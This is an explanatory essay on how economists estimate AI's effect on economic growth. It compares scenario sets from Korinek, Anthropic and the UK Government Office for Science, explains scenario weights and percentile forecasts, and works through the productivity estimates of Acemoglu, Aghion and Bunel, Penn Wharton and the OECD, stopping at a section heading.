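# How Economists Weigh Modest Against Explosive Growth from AI

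## Growth rates, scenarios and probability weights

Economists disagree widely about how much artificial intelligence (AI) will speed up economic growth. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, describe two very different estimates. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US output by less than 2% over ten years, while other researchers think AI could push the growth of world output above 30% a year. Because the estimates differ so much, many economists describe several possible futures instead of one, and some give each future a probability. The question is how much probability they give to the ordinary futures, in which the economy of 2040 or 2050 is a somewhat richer version of today's.

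How fast AI makes the economy grow matters for decisions well outside economics. Defences against pandemics, wars and climate damage take years to build and pay off over decades. A sea wall designed to stand until 2080 is a good investment if towns, tax revenues and building costs in the 2050s are roughly what its planners assume. If world output doubles every three years, those assumptions may fail within a decade, and the money might do more good elsewhere. Davidson (2021) gave a similar reason for studying the subject in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. An estimate of when AI might transform the economy helps such a funder choose between causes. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the research institute of the AI company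 Anthropic, say that existing institutions need only small adjustments if AI's economic effects are modest. But fast growth would not remove the older hazards and could add to them, so a growth forecast is only one input to such decisions.

### Output and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Counting only final goods and services prevents double counting, since the price of a loaf of bread already includes the flour in it. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation, and "growth" without a qualifier means growth in real GDP.

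GDP is also the sum of household consumption, private investment, government spending and net exports, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) glossary entry *Gross domestic product (GDP)*. Because net exports are exports minus imports, a company that fills a new data centre with foreign chips adds to investment but subtracts almost as much through imports. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton observed that AI investment was very large in the third quarter of 2026, but that its net contribution to GDP was more modest because much of the money went on imported goods.

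Single quarters are poor evidence of a trend. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports annualized US growth of 0.1% in the first quarter of 2025, 4% in the second, 0.2% in the fourth, and 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. An annualized rate is the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a whole year. Four weeks earlier, the first official estimate for the third quarter of 2026 had been 3.4%. According to Hamilton, the main change from the previous quarter was a rise in inventories, which are goods that firms have produced but not yet sold.

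Forecasters therefore prefer averages over several years. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a forecasting survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, use five-year periods and this formula:

annualised growth = (real GDP at the end ÷ real GDP at the start)^(1/5) − 1

The result is the constant yearly rate that would have produced the same total growth. In their two-year example, growth of 2.5% and then 2.9% compounds to 5.47%, or 2.70% a year.

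GDP can grow because people work more hours or because each hour yields more. Labour productivity, which is real output per hour worked, rises when workers gain skill, firms adopt better methods or firms buy more equipment. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) calculates total factor productivity (TFP) as real output divided by labour and capital combined, so TFP excludes the gains from buying more equipment.

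Suppose a bakery's staff bake 1,000 loaves in 100 hours. The owner then adds ovens that increase the bakery's capital by 30%, and the same staff bake 1,200 loaves in the same time. Labour productivity has risen by 20%. If capital has a weight of 40% among the inputs, combined inputs have risen by about 11%, and TFP by only about 8%. A boom in data-centre construction could similarly raise output per hour by more than it raises TFP.

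GDP growth is roughly growth in hours worked plus growth in output per hour. If AI raised productivity growth to 4% a year while total hours fell by 1% a year, GDP would grow at about 3%. Claims about AI's effect on productivity are therefore not interchangeable with claims about its effect on GDP growth. Official productivity series differ further from GDP because they usually cover only the nonfarm business sector.

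### How fast is fast

Growth compounds, so differences that look small in a single year become large over a working life. An economy growing at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 25 years (today = 1) | Point of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.6 | US output per head since 1900 |
| 2.4% | 29 | 1.8 | US GDP, five years to the start of 2025 |
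| 2.5% | 28 | 1.9 | |
| 3.5% | 20 | 2.4 | |
| 4.1% | 17 | 2.7 | US GDP, 1951–73 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 11 | |
| 15% | 5.0 | 33 | |
| 30% | 2.6 | about 700 | A common threshold for "explosive" growth |

The reference rates for GDP come from Karger and colleagues. Their main text labels the 2.4% figure 2021–2025, but under the dating rule in their appendix it covers the calendar years 2020 to 2024, which include the pandemic slump. The average depends a good deal on the period chosen. Hamilton, for example, puts mean US growth since 1947 at 3.1%. The US population grew faster in the 1950s and 1960s than it does now, so GDP growth of 4% today would raise income per person faster than it did then. *What will our economic future look like?*, Anthropic's plain-language companion to the paper by Korinek and colleagues, gives the doubling time at 15% growth as 4.5 years, but with yearly compounding it is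 about five.

The fastest rates in the table can also be expressed as years of ordinary progress. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, the economist Matt Clancy calculated that ten years of growth at 20% would produce roughly as much progress as 90 years at 2%.

Incremental growth is growth within or near the range of recent decades, roughly 1% to 4% a year in the United States. The post-war boom of 1951–73 is at the top of that range. Davidson's "standard story" covers a similar range, including both a marked slowdown by 2100 and a rise to about 4% a year.

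Explosive growth is growth far above any historical rate, but definitions differ. Davidson sets the line at 30% a year for gross world product, the combined output of all countries. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used about 20% to 30% as the mark of "transformative" AI. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, speak of growth ten times faster than is typical in today's advanced economies. Taken literally, that would be 20% to 25%, but their exact criterion is stricter and requires world output in some year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This rules out recoveries. If a catastrophe cut world output from 100 to 70 and it then bounced back to 95, the 36% growth that year would not count because output would still be below its earlier peak. Karger and colleagues, summarising this literature, describe explosive growth only as rates "significantly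 higher than recent historical trends", which could easily cover 10%.

Two forecasts of "explosive growth" may also refer to different places or lengths of time. World output can grow slowly while one country's output grows rapidly. One year of 30% growth and four years of 2.5% growth give a five-year average of about 7.5%. An author who looks at single years would call the 30% year explosive, while an author who looks at five-year averages might describe the same period as only very fast growth.

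Growth rates between 4% and 30% have no settled name. Growth of 10% or 15% falls short of Davidson's threshold, but it would multiply the American economy by 11 or 33 in 25 years, which is too fast to reasonably call incremental. So the probability of incremental growth is not 100% minus the probability of explosive growth.

### Scenarios, weights and forecasts

A scenario describes one way the future might go. It need not be a prediction; Korinek and colleagues, for instance, attach no probabilities to theirs. A scenario weight is the probability that an author or survey respondent gives to one scenario in a set. If the scenarios cover every possibility and do not overlap, the weights add to 100%.

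A hypothetical forecaster, Ruth, has two scenarios for 2030. In the "assistant" scenario, AI helps office workers but cannot replace them, and she expects the economy to grow at 2% a year. In the "replacement" scenario, AI can do most office work unaided, and she expects growth of 7% a year. She gives the assistant scenario a weight of 80% and the replacement scenario 20%.

The 2% and 7% figures are conditional forecasts. Each assumes that one scenario has come about, however unlikely Ruth thinks it is. Her unconditional forecast takes into account every possible AI future and anything else that might affect the economy, such as wars and ageing populations. If she reports an average, it is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 7% = 3%, a rate she does not expect in either scenario.

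Many surveys use a median instead, the value that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. Ruth's median is 2%, because she gives that outcome a probability of four fifths. If she came to expect 30% growth in the replacement scenario, her average would rise to 7.6% but her median would stay at 2%. A median close to the present growth rate is therefore compatible with a one-in-five chance of explosive growth, and anyone who wants to know about the extremes has to ask about them separately.

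The gap between two conditional forecasts also doesn't isolate AI's effect on growth. Karger and colleagues caution that worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways. For example, Ruth may think capable AI is more likely in a world with peaceful trade and cheap energy, both of which would raise growth on their own.

So far Ruth has given a single growth rate for each scenario, which makes her look surer than she is. A percentile forecast lets her express her doubt. She thinks growth has a 10% chance of falling below her 10th percentile, a 50% chance of falling below her 50th percentile, or median, and a 10% chance of exceeding her 90th percentile. Suppose her unconditional percentiles, with this doubt included, are 1%, 2.2% and 7%. She then gives an 80% chance to growth between 1% and 7%.

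Those three numbers only place Ruth's probability of incremental growth, between 1% and 4%, somewhere from 40% to 80%, because they don't show how she distributes her probability between 2.2% and 7%. They also don't show how far the top tenth of her probability extends. Her 90th percentile would be the same whether that tenth ended at 8% or ran past 30%.

### What AI can do and how fast the economy grows

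Ruth's scenarios are capability scenarios, which describe what AI can do but don't include growth rates, so she had to supply those herself. A second invented forecaster, Omar, could agree with all her weights and still expect growth of only 3% in the replacement scenario, because he thinks companies will be slow to reorganise. They agree about AI but disagree about how the economy will respond, so Ruth gives a fifth of her probability to very fast growth, while Omar's central forecast is incremental in both scenarios.

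Karger and colleagues designed the capability scenarios in their survey to describe what AI could do. They told respondents not to consider how widely people would use it, since regulation, social norms or slow integration might keep capable systems out of workplaces. They treated a capability as achieved once at least one AI system could do the task about as reliably as a professional, at a computing cost no higher than the professional's pay.

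Several things have to happen before a new AI capability changes GDP. Suppose that in 2030 a company has a car that can drive itself anywhere a person can. Output will hardly change until manufacturers build the cars in large numbers, regulators license them and passengers trust them. The gain then depends on how much of the economy consists of driving and whether the former drivers find other productive work. Korinek said in NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that AI that can do amazing things has no economic impact if nobody uses it. In one scenario he and his colleagues wrote, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, but people still do most of that work without it.

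Rapid growth does not show that AI is very capable, either, since growth in a given quarter may owe more to construction and unsold stock than to anything AI has learned to do. Timing matters too. Someone who gives little weight to very capable AI by 2030 may think it likely by 2040, and so may expect slow growth this decade and fast growth in the next. A 20% weight on very capable AI by 2030 therefore does not imply a 20% chance of explosive growth, or exactly an 80% chance of ordinary growth. To convert scenario weights into growth probabilities, a forecaster needs a probability distribution for growth within each scenario, over a stated period.

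## The scenarios economists have written, and which of them carry probabilities

Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, gave economic policymakers three scenarios to prepare for and put a rough probability on each. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, wrote the article for the magazine of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). He argued that experts disagreed too much about AI for anyone to plan around a single forecast. His scenarios were:

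- Business as usual. AI automates some office work, but the workers it displaces move into new jobs that are on average more productive than their old ones.
- AGI in 20 years, which he labels the "baseline". AI improves gradually until it can do every task that people do for pay.
- AGI in five years, which he labels "aggressive". The end point is the same but arrives four times as fast.

Korinek calls the slower of his two AGI scenarios the "baseline." The word usually means the outcome a forecaster expects if nothing unusual happens, but Korinek doesn't say this scenario is the most likely of his three. The two dates come from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who guessed in May 2023 that AGI was 5 to 20 years away.

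The scenarios rest on two views of human work. In the first, there is no limit to how complex a task people can learn to do. A bookkeeper whose software adds up the columns starts advising clients, and when software can do that too, she moves on to something harder. Economies have worked roughly like this since the Industrial Revolution. In the second view, the brain is a computing device with finite capacity, so there is a limit to how complex a task anyone can do. Once machines can do tasks at that limit, workers have nothing harder to move to.

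The business-as-usual scenario assumes the unlimited picture, and output keeps growing at the pace of past decades. Both AGI scenarios assume the limited picture, and output grows much faster because a shortage of workers no longer holds it back. Wages rise at first in all three scenarios, but in the AGI scenarios they plummet as AI comes close to doing everything.

Korinek gave his probability estimate in a single sentence, writing that he was "highly uncertain" but thought each of his three scenarios had a "greater than 10 percent" chance. That is consistent with just under 80% for business as usual and just over 10% for each of the two AGI scenarios. It is also consistent with 11% for business as usual, 44% for AGI in 20 years and 45% for AGI in five. The three probabilities must add to more than 30%, but they need not add to 100%, because the scenarios leave out other possibilities, such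 as AGI taking 40 years. Korinek used the estimate to argue that policymakers should take every scenario seriously, and a lower bound is enough for that argument.

The estimate is also three years old, and the window for AGI in five years closes at the end of 2028. Korinek has since described the timelines differently. In *How Will AI Fundamentally Transform Our Economy?* (2025), an interview published by the University of Virginia's Darden business school, he said that some experts expected transformative advances within a year or two and others over five to ten years. In an undated Darden article, his three scenarios are business as usual, AGI over 10 to 20 years, and AGI in two to five years. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek 2024) assumes AGI for the sake of clarity, so its conclusions about growth are forecasts conditional on AGI.

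### The model behind the 2023 paths

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, built the model that produces these paths. They break jobs into very small tasks. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling a theory, preparing slides and noticing that a student looks confused. They then rank the tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computing power a machine needs to do each one. At any date, people can do every task, but machines can do only those below a certain threshold of complexity. The threshold rises at a steady exponential rate, much as computing power has grown.

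The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so it is hard to make up for a shortage of one task by doing more of another. For example, a university that produces twice as many slides but has nobody to answer questions does not provide twice as much teaching.

Automation pushes wages in two directions. It lets plentiful machines take over more tasks, which raises output and makes the remaining human work more valuable. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which makes each worker less scarce. To see how these effects combine, write Φ for the share of tasks that machines can do, K for capital, L for labour and A for the general level of productivity. With an elasticity of 0.5, Korinek and Suh's equation for output becomes

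Y = A ÷ [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

The table applies it to an invented economy with four units of capital, one unit of labour and A equal to 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 40% | 2.50 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 55% | 3.60 | 2.62 | 73% |
| 70% | 4.71 | 1.99 | 42% |
| 80% or more | 5.00 | 1.00 | 20% |

Wages peak when machines can do about 55% of tasks and are back where they started at 80%, although a fifth of tasks still need a person. At that point labour is no longer scarcer than capital, so some workers do tasks that machines could do, and a unit of labour earns the same as a unit of capital. Further automation raises output only if the economy also acquires more machines. The fall in wages can be more sudden. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that are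 even harder to substitute for one another, wages climb until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then drop by about 85%.

In reality the stock of capital can grow. Automation raises the return on machines, so people invest in more of them, which makes labour scarce again. Wages therefore depend on how fast automation advances relative to investment. They can rise forever if automation stays slow enough and some tasks always need people, but they collapse if automation becomes complete, however much people save.

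The growth rates in the simulations follow almost directly from the assumptions. Under business as usual, machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year. In the long run the model turns this into growth of 1% ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 2% a year. With full automation, growth depends on how fast machines can produce more machines:

growth = (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) ÷ 2 = 18% a year

Here 0.50 is the yearly output of one unit of capital, 0.10 is the share of capital that wears out each year, 0.04 reflects people's impatience to consume now, and 2 reflects how strongly they prefer steady consumption to saving for later. The 18% is only as reliable as the 0.50, since using 0.30 instead, with the other values unchanged, would lower growth to 8%. Even 18% is below Davidson's 30% threshold for explosive growth.

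An unlimited supply of human tasks doesn't guarantee slow growth, either. If machines took over 5% of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1%, the same formula would give growth of 10%. If they took over more than 18% a year, wages would collapse even though human tasks never ran out. Business as usual requires both slow automation and an endless supply of harder work, so a forecaster who gives it a weight of 60% is assuming at least a 60% chance that both conditions hold.

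Korinek and Suh also simulate a fourth scenario that is missing from the IMF article. In this scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks, perhaps most office work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse, then start growing again after about nine years, once investment has caught up. Because this scenario is neither business as usual nor AGI, it is another reason Korinek's three weights need not add to 100%.

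Several of the model's assumptions speed up growth. It leaves out delays from regulation and slow-moving organisations, and its basic version has no input in fixed supply. When Korinek and Suh add one, such as minerals, growth eventually stops, and wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. They also consider that society might reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, which could keep labour scarce enough for wages to continue rising. Other extensions make growth faster, especially letting AI automate research.

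### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

The September 2026 paper by Korinek and colleagues covers a shorter period than the IMF article and, in most respects, less drastic changes. It stops at 2030, mainly because it leaves out rapid advances in robotics. AI directly affects only "cognitive" occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ about 62% of US workers. Even in the paper's extreme scenario, people still do more than half of today's cognitive work, whereas in the IMF article's aggressive scenario AI can do all human work by 2028. A weight of "greater than 10 percent" on the IMF article's scenario therefore can't be applied to the paper's extreme scenario.

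The paper's authors work for or with Anthropic, which sells AI and so gains if businesses expect a lot from the technology. NPR describes Korinek as Anthropic's head of transformative AI economic studies, and Anthropic says its own Economics team built the model, crediting all five authors with developing it. The paper carries the usual statement that its views are the authors' own, and it includes an extreme scenario with 12% unemployment, which does little to promote AI.

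A scenario in this model consists mainly of assumptions about how many tasks AI can help with, how often people use it for them, how much it raises productivity each time, and whether it replaces or assists the worker. The table gives these assumptions and the main results, all for the start of 2030.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI affects | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
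| How often people use AI for those tasks | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they use it | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP above the no-AI path | 0 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 60% | 59% | 56% | 45% |
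| Cognitive wages relative to the no-AI path | 0 | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages relative to the no-AI path | 0 | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The core of the calculation is a multiplication. The gain in TFP is approximately

0.6 × share of tasks affected × how often people use AI × gain per use

where 0.6 is labour's share of income and the gain per use is a logarithm. For the substantial scenario this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. Because the inputs multiply, moderate differences between them become large differences in the result. No single factor more than triples between the modest scenario and the extreme one, but their product rises twentyfold. Jack Clark of Anthropic told NPR that AI will get "really, really good" but will spread through the economy more slowly. If AI reached the extreme scenario's abilities but people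 used it only as often as in the modest one, the TFP gain would be a third as large, about 5% instead of 14%.

In the substantial scenario, TFP accounts for only 3 percentage points of the 8.3% gain in GDP. Most of the rest comes from investment, because automation makes capital more profitable and the capital stock grows by an extra 14%. The results are therefore sensitive to how readily the economy can add capital, which nobody has measured well for a change of this kind. Under different assumptions about this, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario ranges from 21% to 43%. If the economy adds capital slowly, average wages end up below the no-AI path even though GDP rises.

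Only the modest scenario ends with growth in the incremental range. But the table gives growth rates for a single year, and the scenarios barely differ before 2028. Average growth over the six years from the start of 2024 is about 2.3% a year in the modest scenario, 3.4% in the substantial one and 6.9% in the extreme one. By that measure the substantial scenario is also incremental, although its economy ends the period growing faster than the United States did in any year of the 1990s boom.

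The authors write that they "attach no probabilities" to the three scenarios and that none can yet be ruled out. They chose the scenarios to match the spread of published predictions. The modest one is slightly above Acemoglu's estimate, the substantial one resembles forecasts that banks and consultancies made in 2023, and the extreme one resembles predictions in the literature on AGI. Each scenario is a single path, so assigning probabilities would first require turning each one into a range, and the probabilities would depend on where the boundaries were set.

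Some of the economists who read a draft had views on how likely the scenarios were. According to Anthropic, some felt that the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others felt that the modest one understated what the data already showed. The model leaves out forces that could make any of the scenarios worse. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) points out that the model calculates GDP purely from what the economy can produce. If a fifth of office workers lost their jobs and stopped spending, firms might not find buyers for the extra output. The model also omits recessions, financial crises and catastrophes.

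### What the public's answers imply

Korinek and colleagues also commissioned a survey of 10,980 US adults, which the polling company Morning Consult carried out in August 2026. Respondents said when they expected AI to be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. They also answered questions about how much people would use AI at work, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation. They were not asked to forecast GDP. Korinek and colleagues then ran each person's answers through their model.

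The median results are close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% above the no-AI path in 2030, growth of 5.3% and unemployment of 4.6%. The median respondent expects AI to master six of the eight tasks by 2030, more than the substantial scenario assumes, but expects only about half of AI use to replace the worker, slightly less than even the modest scenario assumes. About 30% of respondents think AI will save no time at all on a task that suits it. The middle half of the growth rates implied by respondents' answers runs from 3% to 10%.

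These figures rest on the 3,259 people, about 30% of the sample, who answered all five questions. They may differ from people who chose "not sure". The model's remaining settings were also fixed at their values for the substantial scenario, so some of the resemblance may result from that choice.

Anthropic reports that around 10% of respondents hold views in line with the extreme scenario. This figure is a share of respondents, not a probability, because the survey recorded one best guess per question and not how sure people were. If every respondent gave the extreme scenario a 10% chance, it might be nobody's best guess. The share could also be 10% because a tenth of respondents were certain of the scenario and everyone else ruled it out.

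### Government and think-tank scenarios

Governments have written scenarios mainly to test their own policies. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British Government Office for Science, groups five scenarios by how capable AI becomes.

| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Economic result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption, minimal uplift |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Significant adoption, modest uplift, considerable job losses |
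| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | A boom, with many new jobs |
| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Widespread job losses, profits go largely overseas |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Substantial growth, widespread job losses, severe safety risks |

Slow Burn is the scenario closest to an ordinary future. Open Frontier has the same slow progress in AI and only a modest economic gain, but security measures struggle to contain many harms. The world's hazards can therefore change even when growth is incremental.

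The report calls its scenarios "not predictions" and treats estimating their likelihood as outside its scope. Probabilities would also be hard to add because of how the office built the scenarios. It made a first set of five in 2023, starting from 32 combinations of extreme outcomes. It removed the combinations that made no sense, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, which need not be the five most likely. The 2026 set updates that work using the same method. Its scenarios overlap, since the real future may combine parts of several or move from one to another, and all of them assume that the British government does nothing new.

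The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank that writes for European policymakers, also has five scenarios, each with two possible endings. They vary in whether AI speeds up its own development and in whether one dominant actor or many competing ones control it. CFG's *The future of AI* states that "there is no business-as-usual scenario", because even the AI that already exists can change work and culture once people use it widely. That is a claim about society, not GDP, so it does not amount to putting zero probability on the first of Korinek's 2023 scenarios. In CFG's "Plateau" scenario, AI runs into technical limits and businesses take years to adopt it. In one of its endings, AI is just another tool by 2029, which would be compatible with growth of 2% a year.

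Economists' sets have a different gap: neither of Korinek's includes catastrophe. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) puts the GDP paths implied by five studies on one chart, which includes human extinction alongside an intelligence explosion, an AGI baseline, widespread adoption and modest growth. O'Neill and colleagues criticise growth as a policy goal and stress the dangers of AI, but their chart is a useful reminder that catastrophe needs a share if the weights on a set of scenarios are to add to 100%.

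### Should scenarios carry probabilities?

The Government Office for Science makes the main argument for leaving probabilities out. It distinguishes risk, where the odds are at least roughly known, from deep uncertainty, where even the range of possible outcomes is unclear. Under deep uncertainty, it argues, calculating probabilities does not resolve anything, and it is better to test how a policy would perform in several very different futures. Publishing a probability can also do harm, because officials who read that one scenario has a 60% chance may prepare only for that one, which is the mistake Korinek warned against in 2023. If a scenario is meant to prompt governments to act, its probability also depends on whether they do.

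The argument works well for measures that are cheap and useful in every scenario, such as the small basic income Korinek suggests, which a government could expand later. It is much weaker when measures compete for the same money, because choosing between them implies a view of how likely each scenario is, even if no one states it.

Suppose a finance ministry is considering a $1 billion retraining programme that would bring benefits of $3 billion if AI displaced workers on a large scale, but only $0.8 billion otherwise. The programme breaks even when the chance of large-scale displacement is 1 in 11, or about 9%, so the ministry's decision to fund or reject it implies a view on whether the chance is above or below that. Even a bound as loose as Korinek's "greater than 10 percent" would be enough to justify the programme. If the benefits without large-scale displacement were only $0.5 billion,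 the break-even chance would rise to 20%, and the ministry could not decide from that bound alone.

Planners who get no weights may also treat every scenario as equally likely without noticing. Each scenario's weight then depends on how many scenarios are in the set. Equal weights would put AGI within 20 years at 67% in Korinek's 2023 set and Take-Off at 20% in the British set, though neither author proposed those numbers. Splitting Take-Off into two versions would raise its combined weight to a third without any new evidence about AI.

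Another advantage of stating probabilities is that people can revise them. In CFG's Plateau scenario, AI agents struggle with long tasks and progress levels off during 2026. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that leading systems can complete about half the time. The Government Office for Science cites METR measurements showing that this length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The tests cover only software, but anyone who had written down a probability for Plateau would have had reason to lower it.

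Korinek called for such revisions in his 2023 article, asking policymakers to appoint teams of experts who would regularly update the scenarios' probabilities using test results, investment, adoption and eventually productivity and employment figures. In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), he said the next year or two would show how fast AI was improving and spreading, though Anthropic's economists added that unrelated economic shocks could obscure the early signs. GDP may be among the last things to change. In *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) listed the signs of an AI take-off, beginning with money, chips and talent flowing into the AI sector and ending with rapid economic growth.

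## Why most estimates of AI's effect on growth are modest

Many of the best-known estimates of AI's effect on productivity multiply the share of the economy's work that AI will affect by the average cost saving in that work, a method Acemoglu (2024) set out in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. Both numbers are well below one, so the product is small. Most economists who got larger results used the same method with different inputs.

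### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate

The method relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an efficient economy, a small cost saving in one activity raises TFP by roughly the percentage saved multiplied by the activity's share of output. Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 2% of GDP and new software cuts its cost by 10%. This frees resources worth 0.2% of GDP for other uses, so TFP rises by about 0.2%. Economists don't need to work out how much bookkeeping helps every other business, because the price businesses pay for it already reflects its value to them.

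Acemoglu applied the theorem to the tasks that make up people's jobs, using four inputs:

TFP gain over ten years = exposed share × profitable share × labour saving × labour's share of costs

- The exposed share is 19.9%. Researchers led by Tyna Eloundou rated how much of each task in a large database of American jobs a language model could do, and Acemoglu used their ratings to estimate the share of GDP in exposed tasks.
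- The profitable share is 23%. It comes from a study of computer vision, which found that AI was worth its cost in only 23% of the vision tasks it could do.
- The labour saving is 27%, the average from two experiments, one on professional writing (40%) and one on customer service (14%).
- Labour's share of costs is 53.5%. AI saves workers' time in this calculation, but not the cost of their offices and equipment.

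The first two inputs give 4.6% of the economy's tasks, and the last two give an average cost saving of 14.4%. Multiplying these two percentages gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu thinks even this estimate may be too high. The experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. He expects smaller savings in tasks where the right answer depends on context, such as diagnosing a patient's persistent cough. Allowing for these smaller savings lowers his estimate to 0.53%.

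Extra investment should make GDP rise by more than TFP. If capital grows in line with output, the GDP gain is roughly the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income. With a labour share of 60%, Acemoglu's estimated TFP gain of 0.66% implies a GDP gain of about 1.1%.

### Changing the inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula as Acemoglu and got a result ten times as large. The table shows how his estimate changes when each of their inputs replaces his, one at a time.

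| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year TFP gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 19.9% | 60% | 2.0% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 1.4% |
| Labour saving | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 0.7% |
| All four | | | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel's change to exposure makes the most difference, but it is also their weakest. The 60% comes from a study that rated the abilities jobs require instead of the tasks they contain. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that this is not a share of GDP, though they expect the GDP share to be similar. Their case for a higher profitable share is stronger. The 23% is based on the assumption that AI never gets cheaper, but computing costs have been falling by about 22% a year, and at that rate the share would reach about 50% within ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80%. The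 higher labour saving comes from adding an experiment on programming, which Acemoglu had left out because its task was so narrow.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, mainly changed the exposed share. Arnon (2025), in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, puts it at 40%, using the same ratings as Acemoglu. Eloundou's team sorted tasks into five categories and gave a score of 0.5 to tasks where AI could do 50% to 90% of the work. According to Arnon, Acemoglu took that score to mean that AI could do half of such a task and left out the whole category. Arnon includes it with a weight of 70%. That change alone would raise Acemoglu's estimate from 0.66% to 1.3%, close to Arnon's own estimate of 1.5% by 2035.

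Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, made larger changes. *Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) replaced the profitable share with forecasts of how many firms will adopt AI. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (2025), Filippucci, Gal and colleagues expect 30% to 60% of American firms to use AI in their core business by 2034. They also assume that a worker who finishes sooner frees up a desk and a computer as well as working time, so they don't multiply by labour's share. Dropping labour's share alone would nearly double Acemoglu's result, to 1.2%. The OECD method can give a much larger number. For example, if half of all tasks are exposed, 60% of firms adopt AI and the gain per task is 30%, the product is 9% over ten years.

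The next table puts the estimates in the same unit, the addition to annual US TFP growth over about ten years.

| Estimate | Percentage points a year | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, adjusted for harder tasks | 0.05 | 0.53% |
| Acemoglu, main estimate | 0.07 | 0.66% |
| Arnon | 0.15 | 1.5% |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2024 paper | 0.25 to 0.6 | 2.5% to 6% |
| Aghion and Bunel, central case | 0.68 | 6.8% |
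| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 paper | up to 0.9 | up to 9% |
| Aghion and Bunel, highest inputs | 1.24 | 12.4% |

The 2026 figure comes from *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), which covers 65 American industries. The 2024 paper also has an upper estimate of 0.9 points, but for labour productivity, which is equivalent to only 0.6 points of TFP. The G7 paper estimates labour productivity gains of 0.4 to 1.3 points for the United States, or very roughly 0.25 to 0.9 points of TFP.

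Summaries often compare unlike figures. The OECD's range of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year is for labour productivity over the next ten years. Penn Wharton's figure of less than 0.04 points is the effect on TFP that remains decades later, once adoption has finished. Karger and colleagues, for example, contrast the two, which makes the gap look at least tenfold. Over the same ten years, Penn Wharton's TFP estimate is 0.15 points a year, a bit over half of the OECD's lowest TFP estimate.

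Even under the highest estimate in the table, growth stays within the incremental range. An extra 1.24 percentage points of TFP growth would add about 1.9 points to GDP growth once the extra investment is included. An economy that would otherwise grow at 2% a year would then grow at about 3.9%, roughly as fast as during the post-war boom.

### Slow adoption

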